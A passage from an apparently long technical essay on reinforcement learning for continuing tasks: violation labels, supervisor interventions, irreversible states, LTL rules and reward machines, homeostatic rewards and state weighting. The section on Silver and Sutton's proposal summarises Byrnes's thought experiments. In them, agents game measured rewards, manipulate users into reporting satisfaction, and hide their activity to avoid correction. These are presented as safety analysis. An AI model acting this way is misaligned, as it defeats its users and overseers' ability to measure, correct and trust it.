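A violation shows what is unacceptable but not what is good. The parked robot in the first table satisfies the limit better than any other, and a large penalty would make parking the best policy. Careful driving earns 0.865 per minute but leaves the robot stuck 3.8 percent of the time, so parking beats it at any penalty above 22.5 per stuck minute.

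Learned constraints can cause the same problem by forbidding too much. Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned on one simulated robot to two others. Two simpler methods had no violations, but their agents earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, even though a violation ended the run. Designers should therefore report a measure of work done alongside any violation rate.

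The usual remedy is a separate reward for the work. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to specify, and that the difficulty is in specifying what to avoid. For the delivery robot, a count of parcels would be enough. When the work is harder to measure, comparisons of clips can supply the reward while violations supply the cost. Alternatively, a supervisor can be told to intervene when the robot does nothing useful, including when it is parked and so never meets the fixed condition for being stuck.

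Labels also become scarce as the agent improves. The delivery robot at first gets stuck about 13 times a day. If its chance of getting stuck falls a hundredfold, it gets stuck about once a week. Estimating either rate to within about 20 percent requires the robot to get stuck about 25 times, which takes two days at the first rate and half a year at the second.

Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that steps without a stop are also informative, but each one adds little when stops are rare. In their error bound, the number of observations needed grows roughly as $1/\big(\rho(1-\rho)\big)$, where $\rho$ is the chance of a stop. This factor is about 100 when $\rho$ is 1 percent and 10,000 when it is 0.01 percent. Very frequent stops cause the same difficulty, because one more mistake hardly changes the outcome.

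A better remedy is to keep the old violations in the training data. A forbidden state usually stays forbidden, so old examples remain valid until the rules change, whereas a success threshold for windows has to rise as the agent improves. The old examples may not cover the new places that a better robot visits, but imagined violations like those Zhang and colleagues use could fill some of these gaps. Another problem is deciding which earlier steps led to a violation, and so how much each state should count.

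Whether a supervisor intervenes depends on their patience as well as the state. In the termination model, after three mistakes of cost 1, a supervisor with $b = 3$ stops the robot with probability 0.5 and one with $b = 7$ with probability 0.018. An algorithm that attributed each stop to the current state alone would rate the same driving very differently depending on the supervisor. A designer can give each supervisor a separate $b$ if the supervisors watch similar situations. Tennenholtz and colleagues fitted one model to all five people.

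Even then, we cannot use the data to separate patience from the general level of the costs. If the observer remembers $w$ steps, adding $k$ to every cost and $wk$ to $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged once the memory is full. This doesn't matter when the agent subtracts the cost from its reward in a continuing task, because a constant offset doesn't change which policy is best. But a limit on the average learned cost would have no fixed meaning, so it is safer to limit something observable, such as stops per day.

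Supervisors also miss mistakes. A robot that makes its mistakes in an unwatched basement will receive few interventions, and an algorithm that treats a lack of intervention as approval will reward it for going there. Unwatched steps should count as missing data. Some requirements, such as a rule that the robot must keep returning to its charger, cannot be expressed as a penalty on each state and need a language for rules about time.

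### When a mistake cannot be undone

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues assume that the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy. This excludes a robot that may park forever and one that falls down a stairwell. An agent that learns from violations may discover an unrecognised irreversible state only by entering it, when the label comes too late for the agent to avoid that state.

The average cost is also a poor guide here. Suppose a wrecked robot incurs a cost of 1 per minute forever. One policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking the robot each minute, so the robot lasts about 17 hours on average. Another has a one-in-a-million chance, so the robot lasts almost two years on average. Both policies are certain to wreck it eventually, so both have a long-run average cost of 1.

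A task with a goal avoids this because reaching the goal ends the danger. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) treats reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states as a constrained average-reward process in which the agent can settle permanently in one of several groups of states. If entering an unsafe state is permanent and costs 1 per step, the average cost is the probability of ending up there. In an endless task, the designer should instead limit the chance of a wreck per step or over a stated period, such as the machine's service life.

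A person can sometimes undo what a robot cannot, for instance by lifting it out of a ditch. *When to Ask for Help*, by Annie Xie and colleagues (2022), proposes that a robot learn to recognise states it cannot get out of on its own, avoid them, and call for help if it enters one. Labelling these irreversible states takes little effort, because every state after the first one is also irreversible until someone helps. A person can therefore find the first one by binary search, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps. But the robot learns from states it has already entered, so this approach cannot protect a plant that no one can repair.

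In that case the agent has to ask before it acts. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets an agent hand any decision to an advisor, and proves that the agent can approach the best possible performance even in an environment with traps and no resets. The agent delegates when it cannot rule out that its intended action would be disastrous, and it learns from what the advisor does. It delegates less often as its uncertainty shrinks.

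The advisor need not be an expert, but Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state. The first assumption is essential, because an advisor who doesn't recognise the stairwell either could lead the robot into it. The proof also covers only finitely many states, actions and possible environments, and the designer has to fix the discount factor in advance. A plant operator could still apply the principle directly, by requiring approval for any action that neither the controller nor a trusted operator has taken before in similar conditions.

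## Stating what must always hold or keep recurring

A penalty on bad states cannot express a rule such as "keep returning to the charger", because no single state breaks it. A robot in a corridor may be on its way to the charger or may never go there again. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, is a language for rules about whole runs. Researchers have since used it to give objectives to learning agents.

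### Goals to reach, maintain and repeat

An LTL formula combines yes-or-no facts about the current state with operators for time. The two most important operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F top | It happens at least once | The car in MountainCar reaches the top |
| G ¬flat | It holds at every step | The battery never runs flat |
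| G F shelf | It keeps happening without end | The robot visits the shelf infinitely often |
| F G upright | It holds forever from some point on | A pendulum swings up and stays up |

G F shelf means that at every moment, another visit to the shelf is still to come. Most ongoing tasks combine goals to maintain, like the battery goal, with goals to repeat, like visiting the shelf.

If a recording shows the battery running flat at step 500, the robot has broken the battery rule, and nothing it does later can change that. Rules of this kind are called safety rules. No finite recording can show that the robot has broken the shelf rule, because a robot that has stayed away from the shelf for a year may still go there tomorrow. A finite recording also can't show that the robot has kept the shelf rule.

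### From a formula to a reward

Suppose the delivery robot also has to keep checking two shelves, A and B, each one step from a central corridor. The rule is G F A ∧ G F B, where ∧ means "and". If the trip to A and back earns an average reward of $x$ per step and the trip to B and back earns $y$, a round that visits both shelves averages $(x+y)/2$, which is never more than the larger of $x$ and $y$. So whatever rewards the designer gives to the moves, a robot that ignores one shelf can do at least as well as one that obeys the rule.

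*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that reward functions that depend only on the current move cannot capture every rule about what must always hold or keep recurring under the average reward, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

The reward also has to depend on what the robot has already done. A small automaton that runs beside the agent can keep track of this. For the two shelves it needs two memory states:

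- In "A next", it waits until the robot reaches A and then switches to "B next".
- In "B next", it waits until the robot reaches B, gives a reward of 1 and switches back to "A next".

A robot that alternates between the shelves earns 1 every four steps, an average of 0.25 per step. A robot that visits only A earns nothing, because the automaton stays in "B next". The robot receives the automaton's state as an extra input, so it can choose different directions from the same spot in the corridor depending on that state.

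A Büchi automaton accepts a run if certain transitions occur infinitely often. The rules that such automata can recognise are called omega-regular, and they include everything LTL can express. An automaton that also outputs rewards is called a reward machine.

The translation can add preferences that the rule does not contain. With three shelves, an automaton that waits for A, then B, then C gives a reward once per round if the robot visits them in that order. If the robot goes A, C, B, it receives a reward only once every two rounds, although it obeys the rule equally well.

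### Learning in one unbroken run

Most earlier methods for learning from such rules used discounted rewards and returned the agent to a starting state during training. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues instead use the average reward and let the agent learn in a single run (*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, 2026).

Their method covers absolute liveness rules. A run that satisfies such a rule still satisfies it if we add any finite stretch of behaviour to its beginning. Adding such a stretch doesn't change the average reward either. F top, G F shelf and F G upright all qualify. G ¬flat does not, because the added stretch might include a flat battery. The designer would have to use the weaker rule F G ¬flat, which allows the battery to run flat any finite number of times.

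The translation has three parts:

1. The automaton gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for any other.
2. The agent gets an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial memory state, at a negative reward $c$. The robot itself does not move.
3. Differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for the average reward, learns a policy for each combination of physical state and memory state.

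The second part is needed because an automaton can get stuck even when the robot cannot. Take the rule "eventually stay in the east wing forever, or eventually stay in the west wing forever". Its automaton has to commit to one wing and cannot switch afterwards, so an agent that committed to the wrong wing could never try the other in a single run. Resetting the memory lets the agent try again without anyone having to move the robot.

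The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is not worthwhile. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the policies that never stop resetting. Any $c$ below $-1/p_{\min}$ is sufficient. For example, if such policies reset at least once every 50 steps on average, a penalty above 50 outweighs everything the agent could earn between resets. The designer usually doesn't know $p_{\min}$, so the penalty needs tuning. Kazemi and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in most of their tests but 150 in one.

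They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the algorithm converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the rule. The proof assumes finitely many states and a communicating process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state, at comparable rates. For a weakly communicating process, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good, the guarantee covers only rules that stay satisfied when a finite beginning is added or removed, such as G F shelf.

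### How little "infinitely often" requires

In a communicating process with finitely many states, an agent that acts at random visits every state infinitely often. It therefore satisfies G F shelf without learning anything. The average reward makes the learned behaviour useful because it gives the agent a reason to visit the shelf often.

That reason can disappear when the agent also has other work. Kazemi and colleagues give an example with two states, one that the agent must visit infinitely often and one that pays 1 per step for staying. An agent that collects $k$ rewards between visits averages

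$$\frac{k}{k+2}$$

The average is 0.90 for $k=18$ and 0.99 for $k=198$. The agent can reach an average of 1 and still obey the rule by making each gap longer than the last. A delivery robot that did this might check the shelf after a day, then after a week, then after a year.

If the shelf needs a visit every hour, the rule should include that time limit. The method does not cover "every hour contains a visit", which is a safety rule because a single missed hour breaks it, but it does cover "from some point on, every hour contains a visit".

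Kazemi and colleagues use random checks to combine a rule with other work. At each step, the agent's reward drops with a small probability and stays low until the agent makes an accepting transition. If the checks are rare enough and the reset penalties large enough, the best policy obeys the rule and comes as close as the designer likes to the highest possible reward. In seven small tasks, the learned policies always satisfied the rule. Their average reward was within 0.005 of the best possible in six tasks and 0.1 below it in the other.

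### Comparison with discounted methods

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two discounted methods, published by Hahn and colleagues in 2019 and Bozkurt and colleagues in 2020. They first trained all three without returning the agent to the start. For each method and task, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, training for 10 million steps with each. The new method succeeded with some combinations in every task, while the older methods failed with all of them in many tasks.

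They then let the older methods return the agent to the start and tuned all three by hand. The table shows training times in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | States | Kazemi and colleagues, no returns to start | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 123 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 202 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
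| doublegrid | 1,296 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on one. It was slower on the two largest, though it had to recover from its mistakes.

Kazemi and colleagues take the results as support for average reward over discounting in continuing tasks. But the older, discounted methods in the first comparison also lacked the action that resets the automaton, and they might have done much better with it. All the tasks were small enough to store a separate value for every state and action, so the results don't show how the method would work with a neural network.

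### What finite experience cannot guarantee

The convergence proof doesn't bound how long learning takes. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that, for most rules, no bound can hold in every environment. An algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a finite number of steps only for rules that a known number of steps can settle, such as "the battery stays charged for the next 100 steps".

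Their argument uses an agent in a room with two buttons. One button opens the way to the goal with probability $p$ per press, and the other opens the way to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Neither place has an exit, although during training the agent may start again. Until a press has worked, the agent can only guess which button is which. To learn the right one with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at least

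$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

steps. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 steps if $p$ is 1 percent and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, so no fixed number is enough. "Never enter the dead end" fails for the same reason as "eventually reach the goal".

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this problem. As $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of steps needed for a 90 percent success rate rose steeply.

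Kazemi and colleagues avoid the result partly by assuming a communicating process, which rules out the dead end. An agent that presses the wrong button can return and try the other, and under an absolute liveness rule its earlier mistakes don't count. They also guarantee only that the agent learns eventually. If the event it needs to observe has a probability of one in a million, the agent may follow the wrong policy for about a million steps.

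A designer who needs a finite guarantee has to supply more information. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that gives one if the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. The designer can also use a rule with a fixed horizon. Several earlier methods replace the rule with an approximation. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes that these approximations match the original rule only at a limit that their parameters can never reach.

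### Learning the rule from demonstrations

If nobody can write the formula down, an algorithm can try to infer it from recordings of people doing the job. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes an algorithm that starts with a prior over possible formulas and updates it with each demonstration. In an earlier version, which Ankit Shah and colleagues published in 2018, the formulas combined three templates: conditions that always hold, events that must eventually happen, and the order in which events must happen. The inferred formulas were more than 90 percent similar to the true ones in both a synthetic task and a real table-setting task.

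Setting a table, however, is a task that ends. A finite recording of an ongoing task is consistent with both "visit the shelf infinitely often" and "never visit it again after today". The algorithm can choose between them only through its prior, or by learning a rule that limits the time between visits, for example to the longest gap in the recordings.

Even among rules that can be tested against the recordings, many usually fit. One way to choose is to favour strict rules. Suppose half of all possible runs satisfy a loose rule and an eighth satisfy a strict one. If the demonstrator picks at random among the permitted runs, a demonstration that fits both rules is four times as likely under the strict one. Five such demonstrations favour the strict rule by a factor of 1,024, before taking the prior into account. As with inferred constraints, this method can mistake a demonstrator's habit for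 a rule.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) narrows the choice of rules by checking whether each candidate would allow a more efficient run than the one demonstrated. If a driver's round takes 12 minutes with a stop at the charger and 9 without, the stop looks like a waste of 3 minutes under a rule that mentions only the shelves, but a rule that includes the charger explains it.

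Some requirements never appear in the demonstrations, so *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) lets the expert add LTL rules to a recorded movement. The system turns each rule into a loss that a learning algorithm can minimise, and adjusts the movement to satisfy the rules while staying close to the original. Innes and Ramamoorthy implemented it on a PR-2 robot.

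### When the rule is slightly wrong

A small error in a learned formula can change the robot's task. If the algorithm learns G F A but misses G F B, the robot visits only shelf A. It then earns a reward of 1 every two steps instead of every four, so its average learned reward doubles even though half the work is not done. A similarity score of 90 percent doesn't show whether the missing part matters.

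Swapping two operators can be a worse mistake. G F charger means the robot keeps returning to the charger, while F G charger means it eventually stays there forever. If the algorithm treats the last state of a recording as permanent, a recording that ends with the robot charging overnight fits both formulas.

Sensor errors also matter more over an endless run. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a flat battery at random, on average once in 10,000 steps. No policy can then satisfy F G ¬flat, so all policies are equally bad under this rule. A numerical limit on how often the battery runs flat would still distinguish them. False readings from a shelf sensor have the opposite effect, because even a robot that stands still will satisfy G F shelf. The average reward is still much higher for real trips to the shelf, which earn 1 every two steps, than for standing still, which earns 1 every 10,000.

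### Keeping a quantity near a set point

Many maintenance goals concern a measured quantity, such as temperature or battery charge, and a yes-or-no rule ignores how far it is from where it should be. Animals have the same problem with body temperature and blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the meeting of a bodily need. The need, or "drive", is the distance $D$ between the current level and a set point, and the reward is the reduction in that distance:

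$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose a plant controller has a set point of 70°C and the plant is at 62°C. Heating the plant to 67°C reduces its distance from the set point from 8 to 3 degrees and gives a reward of 5. Overshooting to 74°C increases the distance to 4 and gives a reward of -1, and returning to 70°C gives a reward of 4. The rewards add up to 8, which equals the starting distance.

This reward totals zero over any cycle that returns to the same temperature, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. By contrast, a robot rewarded for each unit of charge it takes in could keep earning reward by draining and refilling its battery forever.

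But the same cancellation makes this reward useless under the average-reward criterion. A controller that holds the plant at 62°C forever and one that holds it at 70°C both average zero. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable, and that equivalence depends on discounting. Rearranging the discounted return gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

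The starting distance $D_0$ is fixed, so the agent maximises its return by keeping later distances small. A controller that reaches 70°C in one step and stays there has a return of 8, and one that stays at 62°C has a return of 0. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also uses a discounted sum. To use the average reward instead, the designer can set the reward to $-D_t$. The first controller then has an average reward of 0 and the second has -8.

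When there are several quantities, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the state as a point in a space with one dimension for each. The designer has to choose the units. If the battery is 30 percentage points too low and the motor is 4 degrees too hot, the straight-line distance from the target is 30.3, so the motor's temperature barely affects it, even if 4 degrees is dangerous. If any value within a range is acceptable, the designer can set the distance to zero throughout that range.

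### Rewards from real measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents should learn from streams of experience that last for years, rather than from short, separate exchanges. Most of the reward should come from the measured consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a health assistant could use the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could use exam results.

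Having an expert rate an action before seeing its effects has been criticized as human prejudgement. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. People can still give feedback on results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests letting a user steer the agent through a neural network that selects and combines measurements into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns from this reward continually, without needing the task to end, while occasional feedback about the user's satisfaction adjusts the network. A little human data could guide a lot of learning this way.

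The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiment on the reward network. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain how the process would choose between conflicting measurements. Silver's company is now pursuing the agenda without any human data for pre-training, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, an investor.

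In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents may well learn this way but argues that the reward scheme would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Byrnes thinks adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into saying they are satisfied.

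Byrnes applies the same argument to the adjustable network. If the network selects among rewards built from, say, 100 measurements, and an agent could exploit every one of those rewards, a better selection would not make the agent safe.

The delivery robot shows a milder version of this. Suppose its reward combines parcels scanned, distance driven and energy used, and it starts leaving parcels in front of a fire exit. No weighting of these measurements distinguishes a blocked exit from a clear one, so the reward needs a new measurement. If a supervisor complains and the network instead lowers the weight on parcels, the robot may deliver fewer parcels but still block the exit.

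Silver and Sutton anticipate part of the objection. They accept that people have fewer chances to intervene with long-running autonomous agents, and don't promise perfect alignment. But they expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, so that an agent told to make paperclips would change course when people became concerned. Byrnes replies that this works only until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

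A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to keep fixing visible faults such as lying and cheating for now, but to fail on agents that can plan around it. Sutton's response to more general fears about AI doesn't address which reward function to use. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he attributed those fears partly to politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation" rather than a common purpose.

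Byrnes's most alarming examples are thought experiments about agents far more capable than a delivery robot, but the same underlying fault already occurs in simple tasks. The simulated Hopper, for example, dived forward and fell because that earned more reward than hopping. Target ranges would remove the incentive to push a measurement past the top of its range, since the agent would gain nothing by doing so. They would not stop the agent from faking a reading within the range, so the designer also needs measurements that the agent cannot easily alter, such as a recipient's confirmation that a parcel has arrived.

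## Deciding how much each state counts

Whichever signal supplies the reward, some states will count for more than others. Two different weights are involved, and designers easily confuse them. A fit weight $w(s)$ sets how much an error in state $s$ matters when the network learns the reward. A score weight $d(s)$ sets how much the reward in that state matters when someone judges the agent's behaviour. If $y(s)$ is the average label of state $s$ in the data, then

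$$\text{fitting error} = \sum_s w(s)\,\big(r_\phi(s)-y(s)\big)^2, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_s d(s)\, r_\phi(s)$$

The designer can choose the fit weights fairly freely. If the network can give every state its own reward, any positive fit weights lead to the same learned reward, because the network can bring the error to zero in every state. The choice matters only when the network has to compromise between states or has few labels to learn from. Score weights always matter, but the designer doesn't choose them under the average-reward criterion, because they are the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state.

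Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward includes a penalty of 1 for each stuck minute, and the designer wants the network to be especially accurate about those minutes. Counting them 25 times in the fitting error is reasonable. But if the factor of 25 multiplies the reward itself, the penalty becomes 25 per stuck minute. Parking earns more reward than careful driving once the penalty exceeds 22.5, so the robot parks.

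Multiplying rewards by state weights also makes the arbitrary offset matter again. In a continuing task, rewards of 1 for working and 0 for stuck rank policies exactly as rewards of 0 and -1 do. Multiplying the reward for being stuck by 25 leaves the first pair unchanged but turns the second into 0 and -25. Human comparisons often can't show which pair is right.

### Where the robot spends its time

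The score weights also depend on whether the designer discounts. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, cover both cases with one equation. If $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P_\pi(s,s')$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, the weights satisfy

$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_s P_\pi(s,s')\,d(s)$$

One can read this as the long-run behaviour of an agent that jumps back to a starting state with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. At $\gamma=1$ the agent never jumps back, and the equation gives the stationary distribution.

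For the delivery robot, let $x$ be the weight of "stuck" and let $x_0$ be 1 if the robot starts stuck and 0 if it starts working. It gets stuck with probability 0.01 per working minute and stays stuck with probability 0.9, so

$$x = (1-\gamma)x_0 + \gamma\big[0.01(1-x) + 0.9x\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{(1-\gamma)x_0 + 0.01\gamma}{1-0.89\gamma}$$

| $\gamma$ | Weight of "stuck" if it starts working | Weight of "stuck" if it starts stuck |
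|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

At $\gamma=0.9$ the imagined agent restarts every 10 minutes on average. A robot that starts in the working state usually restarts before it gets stuck, and one that starts stuck often restarts before it gets free, so the weight differs twelvefold between the two starting states. Averaging the two figures by how often each state occurs gives 0.091 again, consistent with the discounting identity.

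Discounted weights are right if the machine restarts as often as the discount implies. A robot that returns to the depot for service once a day restarts with a probability of about 1 in 1,440 per minute, so its weights are close to the long-run weights.

Short recordings cause a similar distortion even without discounting. If a technician always starts recording while the robot is working, the robot will be stuck 3.4 percent of the time in ten-minute recordings and 7.7 percent in hour-long ones, compared with 9.1 percent in the long run. A designer who estimates frequencies from such recordings should drop the first part of each one or use longer recordings.

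### When the weights depend on the reward

Using the stationary distribution as the fit weights is circular, because that distribution depends on the policy, the policy depends on the learned reward, and the learned reward depends on the fit weights.

Suppose the robot can take a narrow passage, where it earns 1 if the passage is clear and -3 if it is blocked, or a longer route, where it earns 0. The camera image doesn't show whether the passage is blocked, so the network learns the average reward. At first the robot tries the passage only at night, when it is blocked 10 percent of the time, and the network learns a reward of 0.6. The robot then uses the passage all day and finds it blocked 40 percent of the time, so the next fit gives -0.6. The robot goes back to a few trial trips at night, and the following fit gives 0.6 again.

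Smaller updates would let the robot settle near a mixture in which the passage is blocked a quarter of the time and both routes earn 0. Fixed fit weights would also stop the cycle, but with equal weight on the two cases, the network would learn -1 and the robot would never use the passage, even at night. The better fix is to give the network the time of day, so it doesn't have to average such different situations.

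Methods that match an expert's occupancy, the share of time the expert spends in each state and action, work through this circular dependence in small steps. IPMD, the average-reward method of Wu and colleagues, alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward. If the expert is stuck 3.8 percent of the time and the agent 9.1 percent, and each state has its own reward parameter, the update lowers the reward for being stuck in proportion to the gap of 5.2 percentage points. For a state that the expert occupies for one minute in a million and the agent for two, the update is about 52,000 times smaller.

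The convergence proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. A good delivery robot should stop visiting the worst states altogether, which would violate this assumption.

Reusing old experience causes another difficulty. Kostrikov and colleagues trained their discriminator on a replay buffer, a store of transitions collected throughout training, so it compared the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies. Suppose half the buffer comes from an early policy that was stuck 30 percent of the time, and half from the current policy, which is stuck 4 percent of the time, the same as the expert. Across the whole buffer, the agent is stuck 17 percent of the time. The best discriminator therefore gives a stuck minute a 19 percent chance of coming from the expert, although the correct figure for the current policy is 50 percent. The reward keeps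 pushing the robot away from a state in which it already spends the right amount of time, and may make it more cautious than the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that dividing a state's frequency under the current policy by its frequency in the buffer gives a weight that corrects for the mismatch between the two. They left the weight out because the frequencies are hard to estimate and the weights could make training erratic, and they found that the method worked well without it.

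### Estimating the weights from another policy's data

The correction that Kostrikov and colleagues left out is a density ratio. Older methods computed it for a whole run by multiplying the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at every step. Liu, Tang and colleagues show why this fails over long runs. In their example, the states form a circle, and one policy mostly moves clockwise while the other mostly moves anticlockwise, but both spend the same share of time in every state. If each policy moves in its preferred direction 60 percent of the time, the average squared weight is 1.17 after one step but about 5 million after 100, so a handful of runs would dominate any estimate.

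Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore weight single steps. For a policy $\pi$ and a log recorded under another policy, the average reward is

$$\bar r_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\text{log}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

The robot that drives fast in 21 percent of its working minutes is stuck 5 percent of the time, while a robot that always drives fast would be stuck 9.1 percent of the time. Predicting how the always-fast robot would do from the first robot's log requires counting each stuck minute 1.82 times (9.1 divided by 5) and each working minute 0.96 times. The weight of each fast working minute is then multiplied by 4.75, and careful working minutes get a weight of zero.

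The designer doesn't know the 9.1 percent in advance, so the estimator searches for ratios that satisfy a balance condition in the logged transitions. The weighted traffic into each state must equal that state's weighted share. The estimator then scales the ratios to average 1, because without discounting the condition determines them only up to a constant factor. *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (2020) also covers both the discounted and undiscounted cases, and its discounted version needs an extra term for the starting states, like the $x_0$ in the robot's equation. Ordinary ratio estimators need samples from both policies, but the designer has none from the new policy before running it. *DualDICE* (2019) works from the log alone and doesn't require knowledge of the policy that produced it.

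These methods have become common, but they can only reweight what the log contains. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states the condition as absolute continuity, which means that anything the new policy does with positive probability must also have positive probability in the data. If the logged robot never entered the east wing, reweighting can't reveal what would happen there. Thin coverage is nearly as bad, because if the new policy would spend 5 percent of its time in a place that makes up 0.01 percent of the log, each recorded minute there counts 500 times.

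*Average-DICE* (2025) has a simpler estimator that averages discounted products of action ratios, but it assumes that recorded runs have a finite expected length. A designer would have to cut an endless run before using it.

A density ratio is also valid for only one policy. Each time the reward changes and the agent learns a new policy, the designer has to estimate the ratios again. These methods therefore make each round more accurate but don't remove the circular dependence between the reward and the policy.

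### Weights that fade backwards from an event

A violation, an intervention or a complaint marks a moment when something was wrong, but the cause usually lies somewhat earlier. A simple way to spread the penalty over earlier steps is to label the step $k$ minutes before the event $-\kappa^k$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. This resembles the TW-CRL weight, but the window ends at a real event, so the labels no longer depend on where someone cut the recording.

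Value-learning algorithms already use the same device, called an eligibility trace. In the version that White describes, the credit for an earlier state is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.91$, this factor is about 0.9.

The table compares a decay of 0.9 per minute with one slow enough to leave half the weight after eight hours.

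| Minutes before the event | Decay of 0.9 per minute | Half left after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| 480 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.50 |
| Total over all earlier minutes | 10 | 693 |

The faster decay suits a robot that turned into a cluttered corridor five minutes before it got stuck. But suppose the robot hit a kerb at noon, bent a wheel, and got stuck at 8 p.m. because the wheel no longer steered properly. The kerb then gets almost no weight, and the corridor where the robot stopped gets nearly all the penalty.

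The slower decay counts the kerb, but also everything else the robot did that day. The robot gets stuck about 13 times a day, so an ordinary minute has an average penalty of about 6.3 from later events. The minute with the kerb has 0.5 more. If the events are roughly random, the penalties for ordinary minutes vary by about 1.8, so the robot would have to hit about 50 kerbs before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance.

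Adding a sensor for wheel wear works better than slowing the decay. Once the state includes wear, the labels near the event apply to driving with a bent wheel, and the agent's planning lowers the value of hitting the kerb because that bends the wheel.

The agent's planning already does most of what a fading weight is meant to do. If the reward penalises only the event itself, the learning algorithm learns which earlier actions made the event likely, and it can update this when the policy changes. A penalty the designer attaches to the corridor stays there even after the robot learns to drive through it safely. Fading labels make most sense when the timing of the event is uncertain, as with a supervisor who takes a few seconds to react. A complaint should count from the time of the fault. If a customer complains at nine in the morning about a parcel left in the rain the evening before, fading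 back from nine o'clock penalises the wrong work.

The sum of the labels also matters. With a decay of 0.9 and no rescaling, an event meant to carry a penalty of 1 carries a total penalty of 10, which changes its weight relative to deliveries. Dividing the labels by their sum avoids this.

The learned reward also depends on whether $\kappa^k$ multiplies the label or the fitting error. Suppose the robot has visited a storeroom only once, 30 minutes before an event. If the factor multiplies the label, the storeroom gets a reward of -0.04. If it multiplies the error, the storeroom gets the full -1 however small the weight, because the network has no other label for it.

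The designer can keep steps before a repair from being penalized for later faults by setting the discount to zero at the repair, which clears the trace. White does the same at the end of an episode. But a complete cut can lose real consequences. In a simulated taxi task, White cut off all reward after the pickup, and the taxi ignored which way it would be facing when it left. Its trip cost was 8.0, compared with 7.7 when later rewards still counted at a tenth of their value.

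### Weights learned from preferences

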